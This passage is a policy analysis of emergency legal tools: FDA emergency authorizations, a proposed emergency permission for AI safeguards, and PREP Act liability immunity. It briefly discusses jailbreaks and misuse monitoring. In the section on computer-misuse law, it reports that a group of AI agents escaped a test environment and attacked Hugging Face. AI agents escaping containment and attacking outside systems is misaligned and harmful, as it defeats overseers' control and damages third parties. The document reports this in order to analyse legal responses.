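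The evidence consisted of laboratory experiments and reports on small groups of patients. The best known report, *Hydroxychloroquine and Azithromycin as a Treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret, Lagier and colleagues, 2020), compared 20 French patients who took hydroxychloroquine with 16 who did not. After six days, the treated patients were less likely to have detectable virus in their noses. But the trial was not randomized, and its analysis left out six patients who had started on the drug, including three who went into intensive care and one who died. Leaving out the patients who do worst can make a treatment look better than it is. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

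There was also political pressure. President Donald Trump had publicly praised the drug for more than a week before the authorization. Rick Bright ran the HHS agency that formally requested the authorization. He later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that department leaders had pushed for much wider access, and that he had supported the hospital-only version to limit the damage.

On April 24, the FDA cautioned doctors against using the drug outside hospitals and trials because it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. In May, *Observational Study of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (Geleris, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,376 patients at a New York hospital, 811 of whom had received the drug. After adjusting for how sick the patients were to begin with, the study found no clear difference in the risk of death or of needing a ventilator.

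The decisive evidence came from RECOVERY, a trial in hospitals across Britain that randomly assigned patients to hydroxychloroquine or usual care. Its leaders announced on June 5 that the drug did not reduce deaths. *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020) gives the full results: 27% of 1,561 treated patients died within 28 days, compared with 25% of 3,155 patients given usual care. The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, explaining that the drug was unlikely to work at the authorized doses and that its possible benefits no longer outweighed the risks to the heart.

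The authorization had lasted 79 days. It is difficult to say how much harm it did, because the rush for the drug started earlier. In a CDC study of pharmacy records, Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues (2020) found that new prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine from doctors in specialties that rarely prescribed them rose from 1,143 in February to 75,569 in March. Nearly all of March came before the authorization. By the end of the month, the FDA had listed both drugs as in shortage, a serious problem for people with lupus who depended on hydroxychloroquine.

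Prescribing fell back over the following months, though it remained legal after the revocation because the drug kept its older approvals. The stockpile was left with about 63 million doses that it could no longer distribute for COVID-19. The authorization probably did more damage by making a guess look like an official finding than by releasing the pills.

### The end of the COVID-19 declarations

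The declarations behind all of these authorizations are due to end in December 2026 for devices and in June 2027 for drugs and biological products. HHS announced this on June 30, 2026 and, according to Respiratory Therapy, said the reason was that people now relied less on emergency-authorized products.

The COVID-19 vaccines will not be affected, because the FDA had already revoked their last three emergency authorizations in August 2025. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) cites widespread immunity and approved vaccines for older and higher-risk people, and states that safety concerns were not the reason.

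FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* still lists six COVID-19 drugs. Two, Paxlovid and baricitinib, now have full approval for adults and need the EUA only for younger patients. The other four show how temporary permission can become long-term. Lagevrio, an antiviral pill, has been under an EUA since December 2021. A British trial with about 25,000 mostly vaccinated participants later found that the pill did not reduce hospital admissions or deaths, but the FDA has kept the authorization for high-risk adults who can't use the alternatives. Pemgarda, an antibody treatment, protects people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. If it isn't approved by June 2027, they will lose legal access to it in the ordinary market.

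For devices, the FDA has softened the deadline. If the agency has accepted a manufacturer's application for ordinary clearance for review by December 26, the manufacturer can keep distributing its product until the agency decides, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. The test maker Aptitude (2026) announced in September that its new COVID-19 test had received ordinary clearance and that a combined COVID-19 and flu test was under review. It claims the new COVID-19 test is about three times as sensitive as the one it sold under the EUA. If that is right, the deadline has done some good by giving companies a reason to replace products they had designed in a hurry.

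### Evidence, follow-up and the ability to reverse

The quality of the evidence before authorization is the most obvious difference between the vaccine and hydroxychloroquine. But the FDA should not always wait for good data. In February 2020, its demand for evidence did serious harm because there was no working alternative and laboratories had no samples with which to produce that evidence. A sensible rule would require more evidence when the product will go to healthy people or when waiting would do little harm, and would require the materials for gathering it to be ready beforehand.

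Follow-up data mattered at least as much. The FDA revoked the authorization ten days after RECOVERY's announcement, but finding out that the drug didn't work took longer, and the American authorization did little to help with that. It required hospitals to report side effects, but such reports have no comparison group. RECOVERY began enrolling patients in the same month as the US authorization and had a result by early June. If the FDA had released stockpiled drugs mainly to hospitals taking part in a randomized trial, American patients could have contributed to that result, and it might have come sooner.

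Quick revocation limits how long a mistake lasts, but it doesn't undo the harm already done. The FDA could cancel its antibody test policy in a day, but people who had already received a false positive still believed they were immune. Revocation works best when officials can also find the product's users. Software has an advantage here because an AI developer can usually replace a faulty filter on its own servers for every user at once.

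Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the vaccine had money and scientific talent behind it that would have helped under almost any law. The testing failure still points to a specific risk for AI. Laboratories were freer to act before the emergency declaration than after it, because the emergency process formally required permission for tests that regulators had informally tolerated. AI developers in the United States can mostly patch their models today without asking anyone, so an emergency law that made them apply for permission first would slow them down.

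## Which permissions could speed up AI safeguards

An emergency permission saves time only if the law is what is holding a safeguard up. Someone drafting an AI law could check this with a simple time budget:

T = d + max(L, E) + r

T is the number of days between the first sign of danger and a working safeguard. Detecting the problem and deciding what to do takes d days, legal clearance takes L, engineering and testing take E, and rollout to users takes r. The formula includes only the longer of L and E because lawyers and engineers can work at the same time.

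Here are two invented cases in which detection and decision take 2 days and rollout takes 3.

| Engineering and testing (E) | Total if clearance takes 20 days | Total if clearance takes 2 days | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| 25 days | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the second case, permission arrives before the engineers have finished the safeguard. This is realistic for many protections. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of attacking and strengthening the safeguards on one new model. A fix for a single known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) could take much less time, so fast clearance would help more with small repairs.

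Sometimes the law stops engineers from starting their tests. The legal delay (L) then adds to the engineering time (E), so cutting L from 20 days to 2 saves 18 days however long the engineering takes. Laws that block testing are therefore the best targets for an emergency permission.

A law can also increase L, as one did for American laboratories in February 2020. If a fix takes six days and needs no clearance today, a new ten-day review would delay it by four days.

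### Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

The United States has no general approval requirement for AI models, so L is already close to zero for most filters, monitors and patches, and an AI version of the EUA would often have no requirement to waive. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a law that would let the president force developers to submit models for vetting. The most likely candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense, but they thought even that fit poorly.

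On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary government review of advanced AI models. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which officials help choose. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

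An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the order was for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability, not for incremental versions. If he is right, the order would not cover a new filter for an existing model.

Officials soon went beyond the order's text. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were.

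It is less clear how much control officials had over the list. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's public statement refers to sharing a list of partners, which is not the same as asking for approval. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for wider release, a White House official replied: "No such permission is required or granted."

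OpenAI released the models to everyone on July 9, thirteen days after the limited preview began. Quartz (2026) reports that there were roughly 20 partners and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the models. OpenAI kept testing during the preview, so the thirteen days were not all legal delay. Altman said the company made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

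Officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and OpenAI agreed, apparently without a formal order. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's models, which probably made refusal look risky. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before Commerce acted.

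The rules for future releases are hard to assess from outside. Officials finalized the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that they had not published it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

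A statutory waiver can't do much about an informal request. A deadline might help more, such as a law giving officials three days to object in writing to an urgent safeguard, after which the developer could go ahead. An emergency waiver would be more useful if Congress required testing before release, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises.

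### Export licenses

Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a license from the Commerce Department to send controlled technology abroad or share it with a foreign national inside the United States. These rules rarely matter for a filter that a developer runs on its own servers, but they matter a great deal when the Commerce Department subjects the model itself to export controls.

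That happened to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from June 12 to June 30, 2026, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, and two weeks later let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organizations, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported. Under a similar order, a developer might be unable to let its own foreign engineers repair the flaw that worried the government, or to ask British government testers to check the repair. Neither group could start work until a license arrived, and ordinary applications can take up to 90 days, so L and E add together in this case.

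The Commerce Department's Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception already lets companies share certain hacking tools with users in many countries without applying for a license each time. A similar exception for AI could name the engineers and outside testers who may work on a safeguard while an order is in force. It should not extend to computing power in general, because a loose exception could again let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers abroad. The department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to stop that practice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

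### Antitrust limits on joint action

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Suppose three developers discover that the same jailbreak works on all their models. If only one switches off the affected feature, attackers will move to the other two, so the developers want to switch it off together for ten days while they fix the flaw. A court could treat this as a safety measure or as an illegal agreement.

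Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis of joint slowdowns, says existing laws only partly protect such agreements. In September 2026, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

Sharing technical details of a jailbreak carries much less antitrust risk than coordinating releases. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in 2014 that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats without antitrust trouble. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

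Antitrust lawyers disagree about how much cooperation existing law allows. In Clubic's French report *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and are already lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have hurt their case by talking about a slowdown, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. The report also cites European carmakers that worked together on cleaner exhaust systems, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion. AI developers could make the same mistake if they worked together on safety and then agreed to limit how far they would go.

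Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson described the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect large companies from new rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

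A permission for emergencies could be much narrower. Ball and Frazier note that Title VII of the Defense Production Act already allows companies to make voluntary agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let medical suppliers coordinate on scarce equipment, but not until August 2020, five months into the COVID-19 emergency. AI developers and officials could write their agreement in advance and limit it to a few actions, such as suspending a named feature for up to 14 days. The Justice Department, which reviews business plans on request, could check the draft.

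Of the laws considered here, antitrust is probably the best candidate for an advance permission. A joint suspension needs several companies to act at once. Engineers can carry it out in hours, but legal doubt alone could delay it for weeks.

### Privacy and wiretap rules on monitoring

The federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting a communication unless one party consents. But a developer that scans conversations with its own model usually has a good defense, because users send those messages to its service and typically accept monitoring in the terms of use. OpenAI already checks GPT-5.6's output for cyber and biological misuse as the model produces it, and can review a flagged account across many conversations, and it needed no emergency permission to do so.

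Passing conversations to another company is harder. The Stored Communications Act restricts how communication services disclose the contents of users' messages, though how it applies to AI chatbots is unsettled. It lets a provider give messages to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but this exception doesn't cover sharing them with a rival developer. Developers can avoid much of the problem by sharing the method of an attack without the user's words. If they need to share more, they will also want protection from lawsuits, which an immunity law could provide.

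A developer may also have promised a bank or hospital by contract that it won't read or keep the customer's data. Emergency permission to monitor would not release the developer from that promise unless the statute did so explicitly, and customers would have good reason to object if it did.

### Computer-misuse law and defensive work

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. It protects people from hackers, but it can also stop defenders who need to act on someone else's machine.

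Holland & Knight recount that in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Suppose agents like these had also copied themselves onto servers belonging to 200 small businesses. OpenAI's engineers would know best how to remove them and might write a removal tool in a day, but they would need each owner's consent to use it, and finding 200 owners could take weeks.

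Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, with no exception for defenders. The Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and removing software from a stranger's server goes well beyond research.

Court warrants are a better model than a general license to enter other people's computers. A general license would be a bad idea because a faulty removal tool could shut down a hospital, and American permission would not cover a server in Germany. In April 2021, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious code from hundreds of American email servers under a court order, without asking the owners first. An AI emergency law could have a judge decide requests for such orders within hours.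 Government staff would then carry out the removal with the developer's tool.

### Sector approvals for changed software

Companies in some industries already need approval to change their software. A company that sells an AI tool for reading medical scans may need a new FDA clearance before it changes the tool in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide ordinary clearances within 90 days of review time, so a faster route could save more time here than for almost any other safeguard. Aircraft software has a similar problem because aviation regulators must approve many changes.

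Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. The maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without another application. A plan could cover returning to an earlier version of the software. Changes that only strengthen cybersecurity often need no new clearance either. An emergency permission would therefore mainly help with urgent changes that nobody had foreseen.

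Existing EUA law covers medical devices, including software, but a flaw in software that reads medical scans would rarely support any of the four findings that can start the authorization process.

### An AI version of the EUA test

The table adapts the FDA's four conclusions under section 564 to an AI safeguard. It sketches what a statute might require and gives examples of evidence that a developer could file before an emergency.

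| What the FDA must conclude | Version for an AI safeguard | Evidence to file beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease | The declared hazard could kill or seriously injure people, or disable essential services | Tests of what the model can do; descriptions of how someone could misuse it |
| The product "may be effective" | It is reasonable to believe that the safeguard will reduce the hazard | Results against attacks that the safeguard's designers had not seen |
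| Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks | The same, counting wrongly blocked users, lost privacy and new security flaws | Error rates for ordinary users, hospitals and security staff |
| There is no adequate, approved and available alternative | No measure that is already lawful would work as well in time | A tested plan for restricting or rolling back the model |

The fourth condition would be stricter for AI than for medicine because a developer can often switch off a dangerous feature, whereas the FDA can't stop a virus while it studies a drug. If switching off the feature would work, the developer shouldn't get special permission to use an unproven filter just so it can keep selling the feature.

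Emergency permissions for AI safeguards also need a fifth condition, that a named law is delaying the safeguard. Without this condition, developers might apply for permissions they don't need, which would leave reviewers less time for urgent cases.

The "may be effective" standard for emergency use authorization is probably too low for many filters. A drug trial takes months, but a developer can test a new filter against thousands of recorded attacks in hours, so reviewers could usually ask for the results. They should be wary of high scores on known attacks, because real attackers change their methods.

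The third condition can be harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day for help with computer security, and 200 of them come from attackers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers' requests will stop 180. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests, it will stop about 10,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 55 for every malicious request it stops. That may be acceptable if most people lose only a few minutes, but not if some of them are hospital staff trying to stop an attack in progress.

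OpenAI's description of its work on GPT-5.6 suggests what a file prepared in advance could contain. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work in many situations. It also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards and set up a process for reproducing and fixing new jailbreaks. It acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work and used the preview partly to learn how often. Because this is the company's account of its own product, reviewers would need the underlying results and a chance to repeat some of the tests.

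The government may not have enough reviewers who can study AI safeguards in advance. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI, since renamed, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Without such reviewers, an AI law would lose most of the speed of the EUA process.

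Reviewers also need some independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it. It proposes outside assessments by federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money. Those centers could also examine safeguards. Reports from auditors that companies hire might also help. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by December 31, 2026.

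### Could developers use it to release dangerous models?

A developer might describe a dangerous new model as a safeguard, and could even be sincere, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to roughly 50 organizations and later to about 200, largely so that they could strengthen their defenses, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. OpenAI complained that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept its best tools from defenders. Under a loosely written law, either company could have asked for emergency permission to release its model more widely.

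An emergency waiver would do little harm today, because developers can already release models without permission. But if Congress required testing before release, developers could use the waiver to avoid the tests.

It would be better to define the permission narrowly. It could cover only changes that restrict what an existing model does or who can use it, such as filters, account bans and rollbacks. It would not cover new models, wider access or the publication of model weights. Reviewers could run the same tests of dangerous abilities before and after a change to check that it did not add any. Retraining is harder to check because it can change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended, so a retrained model should need stronger evidence than a new filter.

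The permission should also expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless the developer shows that the safeguard is working. The hydroxychloroquine authorization had no such requirement.

Powerful models for defenders don't fit this narrow definition, and an emergency safeguard law should probably leave them out. If officials choose who gets such a model, they can favor their friends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the executive order's partner selection could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the framework's preview.

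An optional permission could also become a requirement in practice, leaving developers waiting for approval of patches they could have installed at once. A statute could state that nobody needs permission for a safeguard that is already lawful. Executive Order 14409 has similar language about releasing models, but OpenAI still held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked. A stronger statute would forbid officials from penalizing a developer for installing a lawful safeguard without asking first.

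## How the PREP Act removes liability

The PREP Act settles in advance most of the question of who pays if a medical product hurts someone, which permission to use the product leaves open. Its main provision, § 247d–6d of the U.S. Code, protects covered persons from almost every lawsuit over a covered countermeasure. A covered countermeasure is a medical product that fits the act's definition and falls under a declaration by the health secretary. People with serious injuries can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) instead.

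Suppose a hospital gives Halvirin, the fictional pill against Orrin fever, to Ruth Keller, a bus driver, and a nurse misreads the chart and gives her twice the right dose. Ruth survives the fever, but the drug permanently damages her liver. In ordinary times, she could sue the hospital over the nurse's mistake and perhaps the manufacturer over a poor warning. Under a PREP Act declaration, she probably can't sue either.

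### What the health secretary must find and specify

The secretary must first find that a disease or other threat to health is a public health emergency, or that there is a credible risk of it becoming one. Immunity can therefore begin before anyone is ill. He then publishes a declaration in the Federal Register that recommends certain activities, such as making, testing or giving out a product, and states that the immunity applies to them. For each product, he must specify:

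- the disease or threat that the product is for
- the period of immunity, which he can define by dates or by events
- the people and places to which the immunity applies, though he can choose everyone everywhere
- whether the immunity depends on how people obtain the product, for example through a federal contract

The Secretary of Health and Human Services must extend immunity past a declaration's end date to give manufacturers time to take back leftover stock. If the national stockpile acquires a product while a declaration covers it, immunity still applies when officials release the product, even years later.

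When deciding whether to issue a declaration, the secretary must consider how desirable it is to encourage people to develop, sell and use the product. The statute doesn't require him to consider how many people the product might injure, or whether the compensation fund has any money. He may do so anyway, since ASPR's *PREP Act Questions and Answers* notes that HHS can consider other relevant factors. He must send Congress his reasons within 30 days, but he doesn't need its approval.

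The secretary can amend a declaration at any time, but an amendment cannot take away immunity for past uses. Manufacturers can therefore ship a product without worrying that the next secretary will expose them to lawsuits over doses people have already taken.

### Covered persons and covered countermeasures

Covered persons include manufacturers, their suppliers and parent companies, and anyone who licenses technology to them. Distributors are also covered, including trucking companies, airlines and retail pharmacies. A program planner is anyone who runs or advises a program for giving out the product, and can be a state government or a private employer that hosts a vaccination clinic. Health workers who can legally prescribe or give the product under state law count as "qualified persons", and the secretary can add other groups to that category. The act also protects the employees of all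 these people and organizations, and the federal government.

For Halvirin, the covered persons would include the company, the trucking firm that delivered the pills, the hospital and the nurse.

Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists four types of covered countermeasure:

- products against a pandemic or epidemic, including ones that treat the side effects of other such products
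- "security countermeasures", which protect against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents
- drugs, biological products and devices under an EUA
- respirators approved by the federal workplace safety institute, which Congress added in March 2020

A pandemic product qualifies for immunity only if the FDA has approved or cleared it, authorized it for emergency use, or allowed researchers to test it on people. A company can't sell an untested herbal remedy during an outbreak and claim immunity. So the FDA has usually looked at a product before the immunity applies. An AI immunity law would need some other way to keep out bad safeguards.

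### Which claims the immunity blocks

The act defines "loss" broadly to include death, physical and mental injury, the fear of injury, the cost of medical monitoring, property damage and lost business. It bars claims for any of these losses if they have a causal relationship with someone's use of the product, or with a health worker giving it to them. This includes a causal relationship with almost any earlier step, such as design, testing, labeling or sale.

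HHS interprets this to include ordinary carelessness. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) on Andes virus, a rare infection that reached American cruise passengers that spring, gives two examples of claims the act blocks. One alleges that a manufacturer was negligent in creating a vaccine, and the other that a health worker was negligent in prescribing the wrong dose. Ruth's claim about the double dose closely resembles the second.

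The immunity also covers running a distribution site, including security and queues, but only when the activity relates directly to giving out the product. If a badly managed crowd crushes someone waiting for Halvirin at a hospital, the act probably blocks the claim, but it doesn't block a claim by a visitor who breaks a leg on the hospital's faulty staircase on the way to see a friend.

Health workers and program planners are immune only if the recipient is in the population and area that the declaration covers, or if they could reasonably have believed that the recipient was. Manufacturers and distributors don't have to meet this condition. Suppose the Halvirin declaration covers only adults, and a doctor treats a 16-year-old whose medical record wrongly gives her age as 19. The doctor would probably still be immune. The company would be immune even if the doctor had known the girl's real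 age.

A declaration also creates a presumption that anyone who used the product during the period of immunity did so for the disease named in the declaration. Someone who claims to have used the product for another reason has to prove that.

### Willful misconduct

The only exception lets people sue over willful misconduct that caused a death or a serious physical injury. An injury is serious if it threatens the person's life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Ruth's liver damage counts as serious under this definition.

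She would also have to prove that the defendant acted in all three of these ways:

1. intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose
2. knowing that there was no legal or factual justification
3. in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit

A plaintiff must prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". This standard is higher than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. Under the statute, willful misconduct is also a stricter test than negligence or even recklessness (consciously taking an unreasonable risk). Congress told the health secretary to write regulations that narrow the definition further, but gave him no power to widen it.

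The nurse's mistake clearly doesn't qualify, because she didn't intend it. A company that lied about its drug would be a harder case. Suppose Halvirin's maker told the FDA that the drug seriously damages the liver in 1 of every 50 people, while its own records showed 1 in 10. Emails could prove the first two elements. But early reports suggested that the drug cut the death rate from 50% to 25%, so among 100 patients, the company could have expected 25 more to survive and 10 to suffer liver damage. Because the disease is so deadly, the company's lawyers could argue that the drug's benefit still appeared to outweigh the harm, even though the company hid a serious danger.

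Health workers and program planners have further protection if they followed the health secretary's guidance. Health authorities must also have received notice of any relevant death or serious injury within seven days of the worker or planner discovering it.

Manufacturers and distributors have an even stronger defense. If federal drug or public health law regulates their conduct, that conduct cannot count as willful misconduct unless the health secretary or the attorney general has brought an enforcement action over it. The action must end in a remedy such as a conviction, an injunction, a fine or a compulsory recall. If the government drops the case or settles without a remedy, the patient's suit fails. A voluntary recall doesn't count as a remedy, and the revocation of an EUA counts only if the FDA based it on willful misconduct.

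Federal law regulates a drug company's trial data, labels and factories, so this rule covers most complaints an injured patient might have. The rule gives the government an effective veto over private suits against drug companies. The argument for the veto is that regulators understand the evidence better than a jury and can demand a company's records. But HHS may have issued the declaration, authorized the drug and urged people to take it, which gives it an awkward incentive not to find the manufacturer guilty of serious wrongdoing.

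A patient who gets past these obstacles can sue only in the federal trial court in Washington, DC. The complaint must describe each act of misconduct in detail, and a doctor who did not treat the patient must swear that the product caused the injury. Three judges hear the early motions, including any request to dismiss the case. The patient can't demand the company's internal documents until the court has ruled on that request and any immediate appeal is over. This makes a detailed complaint very hard to write, because the best evidence of what a company knew is usually in its own files.

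### State law and judicial review

Besides blocking lawsuits, the PREP Act preempts, or overrides, some state law. While a declaration is in force, states can't impose requirements that differ from those under the act on matters such as a covered countermeasure's design, labeling, sale or use. This protection continues after the declaration ends for anything people did in accordance with it.

During COVID-19, HHS used its power to name "qualified persons" to decide who could give vaccines. Some states did not let pharmacists vaccinate young children, so HHS named pharmacists as qualified persons for children as young as three and took the position that the designation overrode those state laws. HHS thus used a statute about lawsuits to grant permission as well, and officials in another field would likely do the same if a law there copied its wording.

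No federal or state court may review the secretary's actions in issuing or amending a declaration. This rule is more explicit than the similar one for EUAs because it removes the courts' jurisdiction. A judge can still decide whether a particular lawsuit falls within a declaration. If the Halvirin declaration covered only hospitals, a judge could let a patient sue a clinic but could not strike down the declaration on the ground that Orrin fever was never a real threat.

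Manufacturers benefit from knowing that a court cannot cancel their immunity partway through an outbreak, because a cautious insurer would not rely on immunity without that certainty. The drawback is that only the secretary or Congress can end a bad declaration early.

### What the compensation program pays

A separate provision of the U.S. Code, *§ 247d–6e*, governs the CICP and provides for "timely, uniform, and adequate compensation". The CICP's payment rules come from the earlier smallpox program. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of HHS, decides claims.

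| Loss | What the program pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Reasonable and necessary costs | None |
| Lost income | Two-thirds of lost pay, or 75% for people with dependents | $50,000 a year; also a lifetime limit, except for permanent and total disability |
| Death | A payment to certain survivors | Usually tied to the federal benefit for public safety officers killed on duty, about $370,000 in 2021 |
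| Pain and suffering, lawyers' fees | Nothing | Not applicable |

As ASPR explains, the program is the payer of last resort, so HRSA first subtracts whatever health insurance, workers' compensation and other sources will pay. HRSA can pay only if Congress has put money in the fund.

Claimants must file within one year of receiving the product, regardless of when symptoms appear or a doctor identifies the cause. Someone whose illness develops slowly can therefore lose the right to compensation before knowing they are ill.

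Proving the cause is often the hardest part. HRSA needs "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. This standard is hard to meet for a new product because studies that could link it to an injury may not exist for years. To address this, the statute provides for an injury table, which lists injuries that HRSA presumes the product caused if symptoms begin within a set time. But HHS must write the table by regulation, and it also needs compelling evidence to add each injury.

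More than six years after the COVID-19 declaration, HHS still had no such table in force for that disease. *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported in July 2026 that HHS had proposed a rule to create one. *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*, a Malone News article that argues against the immunity, describes a claimant whom a table might have helped. Erica Samp applied for compensation in February 2022 after two doses of Moderna's vaccine, and HRSA denied her claim in 2024 for lack of evidence that the vaccine directly caused her injuries. She sued in May 2026 to make HHS create the table, and the court has paused the case while HHS works on the rule.

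A claimant can ask HRSA to reconsider a denial, but the program's regulations, reprinted in vLex's *Appendix B*, allow no further review, even by a court. Of the claims HRSA had decided by June 2024, it had found only 3% eligible for compensation, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress.

Congress created a more generous program in 1986 for injuries from routine vaccines, such as those against measles. Claimants generally have three years from their first symptoms to file. Officers of a federal court hear their cases and can award lawyers' fees and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* describes the CICP as generally less comprehensive than this program.

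The immunity also blocks many claims for which the CICP pays nothing. The act bars suits over minor injuries, emotional distress and lost business, while the program compensates only deaths and serious physical injuries. A declaration can also apply without geographic limits, but people who receive a product outside the United States can usually claim compensation only if they got it at an American embassy or certain military bases.

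### The COVID-19 and Andes virus declarations

The statute leaves the secretary so much choice that two declarations can have very different effects.

| | COVID-19 (March 2020, as amended in December 2024) | Andes virus (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Any drug, vaccine, test or other device against COVID-19 that fits the act's definition | Favipiravir, an antiviral drug |
| Recipients | Anyone who receives a product in accordance with the declaration | People possibly exposed on one cruise ship, and their close contacts |
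| Added groups of health workers | Many, including pharmacists, students, dentists and veterinarians | None |
| Means of supply | Five routes, including ordinary sale of licensed vaccines | Voluntary use under an FDA research permission |
| End of immunity | December 31, 2029, plus 12 months for leftover stock | July 18, 2026, plus one month for leftover stock |

HHS widened the COVID-19 declaration through 12 numbered amendments over almost five years. It added respirators first, in April 2020, after Congress changed the definition of a covered countermeasure. In August 2020, HHS let pharmacists give children routine vaccines, including ones against diseases other than COVID-19, because the pandemic had disrupted ordinary care.

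The fourth amendment, in December 2020, added health workers who treat patients in other states by phone or video, and extended immunity to more private sales. Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* notes that it also addressed claims about *not* giving someone a product. HHS gave the example of a health worker with one dose of vaccine and two people asking for it. If she gives it to the more vulnerable person and the other falls ill, HHS considers her immune, because she withheld the dose in order to give it to someone else.

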